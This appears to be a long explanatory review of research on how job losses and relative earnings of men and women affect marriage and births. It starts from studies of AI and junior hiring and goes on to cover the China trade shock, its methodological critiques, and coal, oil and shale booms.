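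### Denmark and other studies of AI and jobs

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, reported that AI had small effects on the labour market. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), their 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, finds the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the United States, but also finds that changes in a firm's workforce are unrelated to whether the firm encourages staff to use AI.

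If AI were reducing junior hiring, the largest falls would probably be in firms that encourage its use. The Danish result is therefore evidence against AI as the cause, but it isn't conclusive. Staff may use chatbots without encouragement, and a firm may stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work later. A call centre can also lose contracts because its clients automate, even if it never uses AI.

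Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite in an American study of résumés and job adverts. Junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways that affect hiring.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could also explain the falling share of junior hires in jobs exposed to AI, perhaps because inexperienced staff are harder to train remotely. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied much the same method to the ADP records, exposure to AI still predicted a decline after they accounted for remote work. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

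The Budget Lab at Yale and the Economic Innovation Group both found little or no effect on total employment. The payroll study also found little change in the total, with a large change only among a small group of young workers. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but some of that trend may have begun earlier.

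## How men's and women's earnings may affect marriage

If AI eliminates more of women's jobs than men's, marriage could become more or less common, depending on how earnings affect people's decisions to marry. Social scientists have proposed at least five explanations of this effect. All five predict fewer marriages when men lose work, but their predictions differ when women lose work.

### Specialization

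Gary Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, assumed that two people marry only if both expect to be better off than if they stayed single. A household uses its members' time and the goods they buy to produce things they can't buy, such as companionship and children of their own. Couples gain partly because one partner can earn more while the other does more at home, which economists call specialization.

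Suppose Ben earns $30 an hour and Ann earns $20. Each has 60 hours a week for paid work and housework, and each needs 20 hours of housework done. If they live alone, both work 40 paid hours and they earn $2,000 between them. If they marry, Ben can work 60 paid hours while Ann does all 40 hours of housework and 20 hours of paid work. They then earn $2,200, with the same housework done:

weekly gain = hours of housework that change hands × difference in hourly pay = 20 × ($30 − $20) = $200

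| What happens | Ben's pay | Ann's pay | Weekly gain from specializing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $20 | $200 |
| Ann's pay falls | $30 | $15 | $300 |
| Ann's pay rises | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Ben's pay falls | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Both lose half their pay | $15 | $10 | $100 |

When Ann's pay falls to $15, the couple's income if they marry falls from $2,200 to $2,100. Marriage still becomes more attractive because Ann's income as a single woman falls by more.

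Becker's prediction about relative pay holds only while the man earns more. If Ben's pay fell to $10, the gain would return to $200, provided that Ann did the extra paid work and Ben did the housework. Becker also cited other researchers' finding that a smaller share of people were married in American states where women's pay was higher relative to men's. This is weak evidence, because the states differed in many other ways.

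### Men's work, two incomes and independence

The sociologist William Julius Wilson attributed the gap in marriage between Black and white Americans to differences in men's economic circumstances and incarceration, according to *Race, class, and marriage*, a study of American men's first marriages from 1960 to 2019. This explanation, known as the marriageable men hypothesis, emphasises the number of men with steady work. For example, if a factory closure cuts the number of young men with steady jobs in a town from 80 to 70, ten fewer women can marry a man with a steady job. Women's job losses do not change that number.

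Higher earnings for men don't always lead to more marriages, however. Kearney and Wilson's *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (2017) found that fracking booms in the United States raised men's wages and led to more births, but did not raise marriage rates.

Valerie Oppenheimer, another sociologist, emphasised that couples pool two incomes. Both incomes help pay for a home, and each partner's job is insurance against the loss of the other's. On this view, either partner's job loss makes marriage less likely, because the other gains less from marrying them.

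Social norms may matter too, if couples avoid marriages in which the wife earns more. A woman's own income may also give her independence, because she can more easily turn down a proposal or leave a bad marriage. These explanations lead to different predictions about marriage rates:

| Explanation | Men lose work | Women lose work | Both lose work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Fall, while men still earn more | Rise | Unclear |
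| Marriageable men | Fall | No direct change | Fall |
| Pooled incomes | Fall | Fall | Fall most |
| Norm that husbands earn more | Fall | Rise | Little change if relative pay stays the same |
| Women's independence | Fall | Rise | Unclear |

Evidence that marriage falls when men lose jobs fits every explanation in the table, so it can't show which one is right. Women's job losses are a better test. If marriage falls after women lose work, pooling probably matters more than specialization, norms or independence.

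### Couples in which the wife earns more

The best-known evidence for a norm against wives out-earning their husbands comes from *Gender Identity and Relative Income within Households* (2013). Bertrand, Pan and Kamenica found that the number of couples drops sharply just past the point where the wife earns half of the couple's income. In their data, marriage rates fell when women became more likely to out-earn men. Couples in which the wife earned more were less satisfied and more likely to divorce, and women who could expect to out-earn their husbands were less likely to work.

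Binder and Lam (2022), in *Is There a Male-Breadwinner Norm?*, argue that the distribution of couples' earnings contains no information about the norm. Suppose three men earn $60,000, $45,000 and $30,000 and three women earn $50,000, $38,000 and $25,000. If they pair up in order of earnings, every husband earns more than his wife, even though nobody objects to a wife who earns more. If they paired at random, the wife would earn more in a third of couples on average. Binder and Lam found that simple matching models of this kind closely reproduce the earnings gaps between American spouses. They attribute the sudden drop in the number of couples where the wife's share of earnings passes one half to a cluster of couples with equal earnings.

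Their criticism doesn't affect the findings on divorce and satisfaction. *Relative income within the household, gender norms, and well-being* followed the same people over time and found that men were less satisfied with life when their wives out-earned them. Women were less satisfied when they earned only slightly more than their husbands. But a wife may start to out-earn her husband because he has lost his job or taken a pay cut, and either would make him less satisfied regardless of what she earned.

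Evidence on housework helps distinguish a norm from specialization. If couples divided work to make the most of their time, the lower-paid partner would do more at home. Bertrand and colleagues found instead that the gap between women's and men's unpaid work was larger when the wife earned more than her husband. Their finding on marriage rates is less useful, because specialization and independence also predict fewer marriages when women's relative pay rises.

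### What happened when women's relative pay rose

In *What Women Want*, Shenhav (2015) measured how women's pay relative to men's affected marriage in the United States between 1980 and 2010. Actual wages are a poor guide to this effect because women who don't expect to marry may invest more in their careers, so Shenhav predicted men's and women's wages in each place from national changes in pay by industry and occupation. The logic is the same as in the example of Ashby and Barton, the two towns with different shares of furniture jobs, but applied to wages instead of job losses.

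Shenhav found that a 10% rise in women's relative pay reduced the share of women who were married by 4.7 percentage points, almost entirely because fewer women married for the first time. Over the period studied, marriage among women aged 22 to 44 fell from 73% to 56%, and relative pay explains about a fifth of that fall, or roughly 3.4 points. Higher relative pay also led women to work longer hours and made them more likely to be single parents, but the study found no effect on how many children they had.

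Higher relative pay also made women more likely to be poor, particularly those with less education. Shenhav explains this with a model in which some women marry mainly for money. Suppose marrying a man would leave a woman $200 a week better off, but she would pay $150 a week not to live with him. She marries him, but if his pay falls and the financial gain shrinks to $100, she stays single, even though she has less to live on than if she had married him.

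The published version of *Lowering Standards to Wed?* (Shenhav, 2021) found that higher pay for women relative to men reduced marriage without leading more couples to live together unmarried. The women who married had better-educated husbands. Both results fit the independence explanation, because women with more money of their own can be more selective.

These findings count against pooling as the main influence over those decades, since pooling predicts that better-paid women should marry more. They don't separate specialization from independence or rule out the marriageable men hypothesis. Among workers with a high school education or less, women's relative pay rose mostly because men's pay fell, while among those with some college it rose because women's pay grew.

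Shenhav cites studies of employment with similar results, in which better job prospects for men led to more marriages and births, and better prospects for women led to fewer. Men's prospects have the larger effect on births. By one estimate, employment conditions accounted for between 0% and 34% of the fall in young women's marriage rates in the 1980s.

A fall in women's relative pay would increase marriage if these effects worked in reverse. But women's pay rose gradually over three decades, and a secretary who suddenly loses her job may find it harder to marry than one whose pay has slowly fallen behind men's.

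### Higher earners became more likely to marry

Higher-earning American women used to be less likely to marry, but the pattern has reversed. Eckstein, Keane and Lifshitz (2019), in *Career and Family Decisions*, compared Americans born in 1935 and 1975 and found that married women earned less than single women in the older group but more in the younger one. The literature review in *Job characteristics, marital intentions, and partner-seeking actions*, a study of Japan, links the American change to the growing importance of women's contribution to family income. It also describes interviews in which low-income American women avoided marriage because they felt they lacked the financial stability marriage required.

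Pooling explains this reversal better than specialization does. Becker expected high-earning men to marry low-earning women, other things being equal, because such couples gain the most from dividing the work. But the correlation between husbands' and wives' earnings has risen.

*Social Norms, Labor Market Opportunities, and the Marriage Gap* reports that skilled women marry less than unskilled women in most developed countries. As women's job opportunities improved, this gap widened in some countries and narrowed in others. The paper suggests that disapproval of working women could help explain these patterns.

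Italian data allow a more direct comparison between men and women without work. *First Union Formation in Italy* estimates people's relative risk of marrying, with permanent employees set at 1:

| Employment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 1 | 1 |
| Temporary job | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| No job | 0.32 | 0.65 |

These figures account for the year and the area where people lived. Women without a job were less likely to marry than women with a permanent job, as pooling predicts, but the gap was much larger among men. People in permanent jobs may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to marry, so the figures don't measure the effect of losing a job.

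Shenhav's results are compatible with the reversal. Higher pay may lead some women to turn down marriages they would once have accepted, while high-earning women remain more likely to marry than low-earning ones. Women with good jobs also tend to meet men with good jobs, so their higher marriage rate may partly reflect the men's earnings.

### Explanations beyond jobs

Marriage and births have also fallen for reasons that may have little to do with losing work. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute falling births mainly to "shifting priorities". They argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life as careers, leisure and other pursuits have become more appealing and more socially acceptable.

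The main evidence in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) is that each recent generation of American women has had fewer children by any given age than the one before. A temporary shock, such as a recession, would affect women of different ages in the same few years. The paper also cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 71% of American adults said an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life. Only 26% said the same of having children, and 23% of being married. But a single survey can't show that priorities have changed, and careers may have become more important to women partly because they pay better.

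Money affects births, but not by much. Kearney and Levine cite a review in which payments worth 10% of a household's budget raised births by 0.5% to 4.1%. At the top of that range, giving $8,500 to each American household with a woman of childbearing age would raise the fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69 children per woman. If losses worked the same way, a 10% fall in household income would reduce births by about 4% at most. Losing a job could have a larger effect because it also makes future income uncertain.

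Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, puts more weight on a mismatch between what women and men want. Claudia Goldin, a Nobel-winning economic historian, argues that educated women hesitate to have children when they can't be sure the father will share the work. In her model, a graduate who has a child with an undependable man can no longer do a graduate job, so she has a child only if:

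share of dependable men > 1 − value of a child ÷ (graduate pay − other pay)

Suppose a woman graduate values a child at 40, and graduate work pays 140 while other work pays 40. She has a child if more than 60% of men are dependable (1 − 40 ÷ 100, where 100 is the pay gap). If graduate pay rises to 200, the threshold rises to 75%, because she has more pay to lose. A fall in graduate pay would lower the threshold and could raise births among graduates, though fewer women might then go to college.

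Goldin attributes much of the change in the United States to the contraceptive pill, which allowed single women to postpone marriage and train for careers. The typical age at first marriage rose by almost three years between graduates born in 1948 and those born in 1961. The share of graduates without children reached 28% for women born in 1955, then fell to 17.5% for those born in 1974, so it became easier for some women to combine a career with children.

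Critics object that births have kept falling even as men and women share housework more equally (Pringle, 2026, *Women want 'dads,' not 'duds'*). This is a weak test of the theory because the division of housework changed very little over the past decade. Goldin told Pringle that it remains unclear how men can credibly commit to sharing the work.

Smartphones may have reduced marriage by changing how young people spend their time. *Disengaged* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) studies Americans aged 21 to 30 without four-year degrees. Single men in this group spent 34 more minutes a day alone on screens in 2015–19 than in 2003–07, and 20 fewer minutes with friends, while their working time hardly changed. Within the same commuting zone, people who grew up with 4G mobile internet married at lower rates than people slightly older.

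Marriage among these men declined faster before smartphones spread, which is a problem for this explanation. The share who were married fell by about 1.7 percentage points a year before 2007 and by about 0.6 points a year afterwards. The 4G effect also appears among women with and without degrees but not among men with degrees. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo treat the comparison as supporting evidence, not as a measure of how many marriages smartphones prevented.

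Their study also raises the possibility that marriage affects work. The married men in their sample were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely than single men to have a job or be looking for one. If that gap stays the same, the decline in marriage accounts for about a third of the fall in these men's labour force participation. Part of the gap probably exists because men with better prospects are more likely to marry. But if marriage itself encourages men to work, a fall in marriage could reduce the number of men working in a town even if no local employer had cut jobs.

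## The China shock and the American family

From the 1990s to the early 2010s, fast-growing imports from China cost many American factory workers their jobs, an episode economists call the China shock. Some towns lost far more jobs than others, and the imports hit some industries that employed mostly men and others that employed many women. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) used these differences to estimate how losing work affected marriage, births and the homes children grew up in. They found that marriage fell faster where men's jobs disappeared and more slowly where women's did.

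### Measuring the loss of men's and women's jobs

The study covers the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States in two periods, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2014. It calculates each zone's import exposure from the industries its people worked in:

import exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1990 × growth in US imports from China in that industry ÷ size of the US market for its goods in 1991)

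A unit trade shock is a rise of one percentage point in import exposure. Average exposure rose by 0.95 points in the 1990s and by 1.15 points per decade after 2000, so a unit shock is about as large as the average zone's increase over ten years.

Furniture factories provide 20% of the jobs in Ashby and 5% in Barton, the two invented towns. If the growth in Chinese furniture imports equalled 10% of the American furniture market, import exposure would rise by 2 points in Ashby (0.20 × 10) and 0.5 points in Barton (0.05 × 10).

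To separate men's losses from women's, the researchers divided each industry's contribution according to who held its jobs:

male-industry shock = sum over industries of (men's share of the industry's jobs in the zone × the industry's contribution to import exposure)

The female-industry shock uses women's share instead, so the two add up to the total. If men held 70% of Ashby's furniture jobs, its 2 points would split into 1.4 for men and 0.6 for women. Nationally, 60% of the rise in import exposure fell on men's jobs.

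American imports can also rise because American factories are failing for reasons unrelated to China, or because Americans are buying more. So the researchers predicted each zone's import exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) and from the zone's mix of jobs ten years earlier. If Chinese furniture sells well in Denmark and Japan as well as in Ohio, the cause is probably in China. They also compared zones with similar shares of manufacturing jobs, so the results depend more on what a town's factories made than on how many factories it had.

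They tested whether the places later hit by Chinese import competition had already been losing jobs. They found no such losses in the 1980s and job gains in the 1970s. The test covers only employment, so it doesn't rule out that marriage was already declining faster in these places.

### Work, idleness and early deaths

A unit trade shock reduced the share of men aged 18 to 39 working in manufacturing by 0.99 percentage points and the share of women by 1.09 points. In 1990, 17.4% of men and 8.7% of women worked in manufacturing, so the loss relative to initial employment was about twice as large for women.

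Men's total employment nevertheless fell by more than women's, by about 1.5 points compared with 0.9, because men also lost jobs outside manufacturing. Some of these jobs were probably in industries that supply factories, such as mining. Men's annual earnings fell relative to women's at almost every level of pay. This relative fall equalled 6% of men's 1990 earnings near the bottom of the pay scale and 2% in the middle.

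Each shock reduced manufacturing employment mainly for the sex it was meant to affect. A one-unit male-industry shock cut men's manufacturing employment by 2.59 percentage points and hardly changed women's. A one-unit female-industry shock cut women's by 2.56 points and raised men's by 0.82, though the increase was only marginally significant.

Young men and women also responded differently to the loss of work. Among people aged 18 to 25, almost all the fall in women's employment was matched by a rise in their school and college enrolment. Young men were more likely to be idle, meaning neither working nor studying. A unit shock raised men's idleness by 0.66 points relative to women's, and a shock to male-dominated industries raised it by 2.6 points.

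A unit shock also widened the gap in death rates between young men and women by 64 deaths per 100,000 over a decade, a 7% increase from 936. Drug and alcohol poisoning, HIV/AIDS and homicide account for most of the increase, although the homicide estimate is less certain. Suicide rates among men and women did not diverge.

Men's share of a commuting zone's young adults fell by a quarter of a percentage point for each unit of the shock. Deaths explain only about 14% of that fall, and the rest could reflect migration, prison or homelessness. Autor and colleagues suggest that for every man who died, drug use or exposure to violence made others less attractive as husbands.

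### Marriage, births and children

The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of shock over a decade. The effects are in percentage points, except for births, which are per 1,000 women aged 20 to 39. The other figures for women cover ages 18 to 39.

| Outcome | Level in 1990 | Average change per decade | Unit trade shock | Unit male-industry shock | Unit female-industry shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
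| Women currently married | 53.1 | −6.92 | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
| Women never married | 34.8 | +8.55 | +1.16 | +4.23 | −2.32 |
| Births | 86.9 | −1.45 | −1.54 | −4.65 | +2.01 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | 24.0 | +6.56 | +0.52 | +3.28 | −2.62 |
| Children in poverty | 18.0 | +1.65 | +0.61 | +2.13 | −1.12 |
| Children with a single parent and no partner in the home | 16.8 | +1.79 | +0.30 | +1.43 | −0.98 |

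The last two columns matter most. Marriage and births fell when men's jobs disappeared, but rose relative to other places when women's jobs did. Marriage was declining everywhere, so in a zone with a unit female-industry shock, the married share would still have fallen by about 5 points in an average decade instead of 7.

The opposite effects allow a rough calculation of when a mixed shock would leave marriage unchanged:

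change in the married share = −3.57 × male-industry shock + 2.03 × female-industry shock

If a unit shock fell 60% on men's jobs, as the China shock did on average, the married share would fall by 1.3 points. This is a little more than the 0.95 in the table, which comes from a separate calculation that ignores the split between men's and women's jobs. For marriage, the effects of the shocks to men's and women's jobs cancel out when about 64% of the total shock falls on women's jobs. For births, they cancel out at about 70%. These break-even points are approximate because zones that lost many men's jobs tended to lose many women's jobs too (the correlation between the two shocks was 0.80).

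The share of young women living with an unmarried partner also fell, by 0.22 points per unit shock, so couples were not simply living together instead of marrying.

Births fell less than marriages did. A unit shock raised the share of women who had never married by 1.16 percentage points but reduced the share with children at home by only 0.66 points. A larger proportion of mothers were therefore unmarried, and more children were poor. Female-industry shocks were associated with less child poverty, but that estimate is not statistically significant.

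### How much of the decline in marriage

Each one-point rise in import exposure reduced the married share by 0.95 points. The married share fell by an average of 6.92 points a decade, so trade with China might account for about a seventh of the decline. Autor and colleagues reach a similar figure for the whole 24-year period. Import exposure rose by 0.95 points in the first decade and by 1.15 points per decade over the next 14 years, or about 2.56 points in total. Multiplying that by the 0.95-point effect on marriage gives 2.4 points of the total fall of 16.7.

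The ratio is a useful guide to the size of the effect. Even if the estimate is right, about six-sevenths of the decline had other causes. The ratio is less reliable as a measure of what would have happened without Chinese competition.

The average change is the net result of influences that pushed in both directions. This is clearest for births, where the effect of a unit shock (−1.54) is larger than the average fall (−1.45). Taken literally, these figures mean that Chinese imports explain 106% of the decline, so something else was probably raising births at the same time.

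The calculation also applies the estimate to all the growth in Chinese imports, including growth that came from American demand. When the same economists allowed for this in an earlier study of manufacturing jobs, their estimate of the national loss fell from 2 million jobs to 982,000. A similar reduction would lower the effect on marriage to about 1.2 points, or 7% of the decline.

The study measures the share of women aged 18 to 39 who are married when surveyed, so it can't distinguish women who marry later, say at 41, from women who never marry.

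### Becker's explanation or Wilson's

Autor and colleagues interpret their main result as support for Becker's theory of specialization, because the earnings gap between men and women narrows when men lose jobs and widens when women do.

They also say they can't cleanly separate this explanation from Wilson's marriageable men hypothesis. The China shock reduced men's employment and earnings in absolute terms and relative to women's, so both theories predict fewer marriages. A test would need places where men's and women's earnings fell equally, or where women's rose while men's stayed the same.

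The female-industry shocks come closer to such a test, because Wilson's account doesn't predict more marriages when women lose work. But these shocks also coincided with slightly higher manufacturing employment among men, which could have raised marriage by itself. Wilson's account does better on children, because he expected the loss of men's work to leave more mothers unmarried, and Becker's model doesn't cover births outside marriage.

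The result for women counts against pooled incomes as the dominant influence among these workers. But it fits specialization, the norm that husbands should earn more, and the explanation based on women's independence equally well.

### Criticism of the method

The method comes from the three economists' 2013 study of manufacturing jobs. Most critics have re-examined that study rather than the one on marriage, but their objections also apply to the marriage study to the extent that it uses the same design.

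Using other rich countries' imports removes influences specific to the United States. According to *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026), a review of the method, this makes it more plausible that the measured import growth came from changes in China. This approach would not remove the influence of a change that affected the same industries in all rich countries, such as a new machine that replaced furniture workers in both Denmark and Ohio.

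A related problem is that Chinese imports grew faster after 2000, when American manufacturing also declined faster, perhaps partly because of automation. In the 2013 study, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing by 0.596 percentage points. In *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018) argued that this estimate attributes the whole difference between the decades to China. When they compared industries only within the same decade, the effect fell to 0.267 points, 55% smaller but still statistically significant. They also found almost no link between the import shocks and manufacturing employment two decades earlier, which suggests that the remaining effect is real.

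The marriage study has similar controls, so its estimates might shrink too. If the effect on marriage fell by the same 55%, a unit shock would reduce the married share by about 0.4 points, or 6% of the average decline. A general slump in manufacturing towns after 2000 is a weaker explanation for the contrast between men's and women's jobs, because it would probably have pushed marriage in the same direction whoever held the jobs. A slump confined to industries that employ men could still produce that contrast.

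The usual margins of error are also too narrow. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart face the same import shock and probably many of the same other problems, so they aren't independent evidence. In simulations cited by Borusyak and colleagues, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (*Shift-Share Designs*, 2018) replaced the real shocks with random ones that had no effect. Standard tests should find a false effect 5% of the time, but they found one up to 55% of the time.

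The marriage study groups its margins of error by state, which doesn't solve this problem. How much it matters depends on how far each estimate is from zero:

| Estimate | Effect | Standard error | Increase in standard error that would make it insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married share, unit trade shock | −0.95 | 0.30 | 62% |
| Married share, male-industry shock | −3.57 | 0.62 | 194% |
| Married share, female-industry shock | +2.03 | 0.55 | 88% |
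| Births, female-industry shock | +2.01 | 0.87 | 18% |

The finding that marriage fell after men's job losses would hold up after a large correction, but a small one might overturn the finding that births rose after women's job losses.

Another criticism concerns the check for earlier trends. Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, points out that researchers often compare places that had the same characteristics just before a shock, which can hide earlier differences between them. Suppose manufacturing made up 20% of jobs in two zones in 1990, but its share had fallen from 26% in the first and from 22% in the second. Treating the zones as alike ignores the much larger loss in the first and distorts any test of whether they were on similar paths.

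Arora repeated the 2013 study's check with characteristics measured at different dates. In the latest period before the shock, the link between import exposure and the outcome was −0.02 with 1990 characteristics, which looks like no trend, but 0.12 with 1975 characteristics. A flat trend before the shock is therefore weaker support for the estimated effect of Chinese imports than it seems, though the difference doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

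The effect of imports may also differ from place to place. De Chaisemartin and Lei (2021), in *More Robust Estimators for Panel Bartik Designs*, showed that the standard calculation can give some places a negative weight, so the result may not be an ordinary average of local effects. Two alternative methods gave job losses twice as large as the 2013 estimate. AEI's *You Autor Know* (2025), a critical review from an American think tank, describes the same research as producing imprecise estimates, two out of three of them positive. The accounts may refer to different versions, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on this work for either side.

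AEI mainly objects that comparisons between places can't measure a national effect. Cheap Chinese parts may have helped factories everywhere, and cheap goods left families with more to spend. American exports to China also created jobs, and without Chinese imports Americans might have bought more from Vietnam. The 2013 estimates also imply a fairly modest difference between places. In a heavily exposed zone with 200,000 working-age people, about 2,700 fewer people would have had manufacturing jobs in 2007 than in a lightly exposed zone of the same size.

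AEI says that its criticism largely applies to outcomes other than jobs, but it doesn't re-estimate any of them. The objection weakens the claim that China caused 2.4 points of the national fall in marriage, because that claim turns local differences into a national total. It doesn't undermine the finding that marriage fell faster in towns that lost men's jobs than in towns that lost women's, because that finding only compares places.

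### Who recovered

Jobs eventually returned to the places hurt by Chinese import competition, but they went mostly to different people. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers through Census Bureau records in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They measured import growth only from 2000 to 2007, which avoids comparing a fast decade with a slow one, and again compared places with similar shares of manufacturing jobs.

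Their results are for a one-standard-deviation difference in import exposure, so the sizes aren't comparable with those for a unit trade shock. Job changes are given as percentages of each zone's working-age population in 2000.

| Effect of higher import exposure, points | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
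| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 the more exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, yet a smaller share of their people had one, because their population had grown faster than the number of jobs. If a town of 1,000 working-age people with 700 jobs grows to 1,050 people with 721 jobs, it has 21 more jobs but its employment rate falls from 70% to 68.7%. Immigrants and young Hispanic Americans accounted for much of the population growth, and fewer local workers than usual left for jobs elsewhere.

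Nearly three-quarters of the net job gains went to women. Women held only about a third of factory jobs in 2000 but lost almost the same number as men, partly because textile mills employed many women. Women then gained more than twice as many jobs as men in the growing industries, mainly schools, healthcare and shops. These industries generally pay similar workers less than manufacturing does.

The extra adult women who entered work were immigrants, and the extra young women were immigrants or American-born Hispanic women who had been under 18 in 2000. The records don't support the idea that the women who gained jobs were the wives of laid-off factory workers trying to make up for a lost wage.

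People who already worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse. For each standard deviation of import exposure, their employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower by 2010. The rate had mostly caught up by 2019, but more of them worked outside manufacturing, often in lower-paying industries. Those who started on low or middling pay were less likely to move up to well-paid jobs, while the best-paid recovered nearly all their lost employment. Very few exposed workers moved away, and they were less likely than others to take a job in another commuting zone.

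There is little reason to expect this kind of recovery to revive marriage. A recovery that creates more jobs for women than for men could reduce marriage further if marriage depends on men's earnings relative to women's. If it depends instead on the number of men with steady work, the new jobs would help only to the extent that men got them. Either effect could differ among the newcomers, who may not share the laid-off factory workers' attitudes to marriage.

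The marriage study's data end in about 2014, before most of the rebound in jobs. Autor and colleagues list the long-run effects on poverty and children among the open questions. The 2019 study also did not settle whether better work for men would reverse the fall in marriage. Places where men's jobs came back, or boomed for the first time, are a better test of that than towns where hospital jobs replaced furniture factory jobs.

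## Coal, shale gas and industrial robots

Chinese imports are one of several things that have changed the demand for men's work. Men make up an even larger share of workers in coal, steel and oil than in most factories, and coal and oil have had booms as well as busts. Industrial robots have replaced factory workers in countries with very different welfare systems. Marriage fell when coal and oil jobs disappeared, as it did after Chinese imports grew. But when men gained work, marriage rose in only one of three booms.

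### Coal and steel regions

Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2000), in *Are We Understating the Impact of Economic Conditions on Welfare Rolls?*, studied coal and steel, two industries that paid high wages to men with little schooling. In 1970, men held 97.3% of coal jobs in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and 92.7% of steel jobs in eight steel-producing states. Two-thirds of the coal workers had not finished high school.

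The price of coal rose in the 1970s because of regulatory changes and the 1973 oil embargo, then fell in the 1980s. In Pike County, Kentucky, income per person rose from 56% of the national average in 1969 to 90% in 1980, then dropped to 63% by 1988. The steel industry collapsed after 1979, partly because of foreign competition. Between 1979 and 1987, total earnings fell by 26% in the Illinois counties with the most steel jobs and rose by 5% in those with the fewest.

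The three economists compared counties within the same state, much as in the example of Ashby and Barton. They measured spending on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families, from 1970 to 1987 in the steel states and from 1970 to 1993 in the coal states. A 10% rise in a county's earnings cut this spending by 7.3% when coal caused the rise and by 8.0% when steel did. When they counted changes in earnings from any cause, the effect in the steel states was only 0.2%. Lasting changes in well-paid work for men therefore probably matter much more than ordinary fluctuations.

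Welfare spending is an indirect measure of family change because it rises both when more parents raise children alone and when existing single parents become poorer. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2003), in *Does the availability of high-wage jobs for low-skilled men affect welfare expenditures?*, attributed part of the fall in spending during the coal boom to a decline in single-parent households. Their estimates don't show whether booms and busts have equal and opposite effects on families, because that would require analyzing each separately.

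### Booms and busts in coal and oil

Li (2018), in *Essays on the Responses to Local Labor Market Shocks*, made that separation for American counties between 1969 and 1988. The coal counties were in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and the oil counties were mostly in the South and Midwest. Li predicted each county's earnings from national fuel prices and either the county's coal reserves or its share of jobs in oil and gas. The table shows the effect of a 10% change in earnings per person.

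| Episode | Earnings | Births within marriage | Births outside marriage | Share of young women married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal boom, 1969–77 | +10% | +5% | −14% | Rose |
| Coal bust, 1983–88 | −10% | −6% | +7% | Fell |
| Oil boom, 1973–82 | +10% | +7% | +14% | Little change |
| Oil bust, 1983–88 | −10% | −9% | +5% | Fell |

The results for the two busts are similar to each other and to those for Chinese imports. Both booms raised births within marriage, but their other results differ. In coal counties, better pay for men brought more marriages and fewer births outside marriage, as Wilson's marriageable men hypothesis predicts. In oil counties, births rose among both married and unmarried parents. The coal boom results are less certain, because coal prices predicted earnings less reliably than oil prices did.

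Li concluded that reversing a local decline may not undo all the damage. But the coal counties don't fit that view well, because marriage rose there during a boom that followed decades of decline.

### The shale boom

From the mid-2000s, cheaper drilling methods made it profitable to extract oil and gas by fracking, which fractures shale rock with pressurised liquid. Kearney and Wilson used this boom to test whether better pay for men without degrees would increase marriage. They compared 2,044 areas, each with roughly 100,000 people or more, from 1997 to 2012. Drilling companies might choose places that were already changing, so the economists predicted each area's production using only the year and the shale formations beneath it. They left out North Dakota and Montana, where many workers had moved in.

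For each extra $1,000 of predicted production per resident, men's average earnings rose by 3.8% and the number of jobs held by men by 5.2%. Births rose by about 6 a year per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34, with 3.6 to married women and 2.4 to unmarried women. Even the top tenth of producing areas averaged only $500 to $600 per resident, so births there rose by about 3 per 1,000, or 3%.

The shares of young women who were married, newly married, divorced or living with a partner showed no detectable change, and the small estimates mostly pointed towards less marriage. Comparing 2000 directly with 2011, to give couples more time, didn't show an increase in marriage either. The results for births are less robust. When Kearney and Wilson allowed each area its own trend, the rise in births outside marriage disappeared and the rise in births within marriage shrank, though they argue that this adjustment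 removes part of the real effect.

They repeated the analysis for the Appalachian coal boom. A 10% rise in earnings there cut the share of women who had never married by 9.6% and births outside marriage by 25.5%. They suggest that social norms explain the contrast. By 2014 more than 40% of American births were to unmarried mothers, so a couple with more money could have a child without feeling they had to marry first.

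Births outside marriage rose in Li's oil counties in the 1970s, when such births were still much less common nationally, so the passage of time can't be the whole explanation. Norms may have differed between Appalachia and the oil states, as Li suggests. Women's pay may be another reason. The shale boom raised women's earnings per job by about half as much as men's, which may have offset some of the effect of men's higher pay.

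### Why better jobs for men might not restore marriage

The oil and shale booms are evidence against the idea that bringing back factory jobs for men would increase marriage, even if losing those jobs reduced it. Judging by the booms, a town that gained well-paid work for men might have more children without having more married couples. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023), Kearney wrote that the shale research casts doubt on the idea that improving men's economic position will necessarily raise marriage rates.

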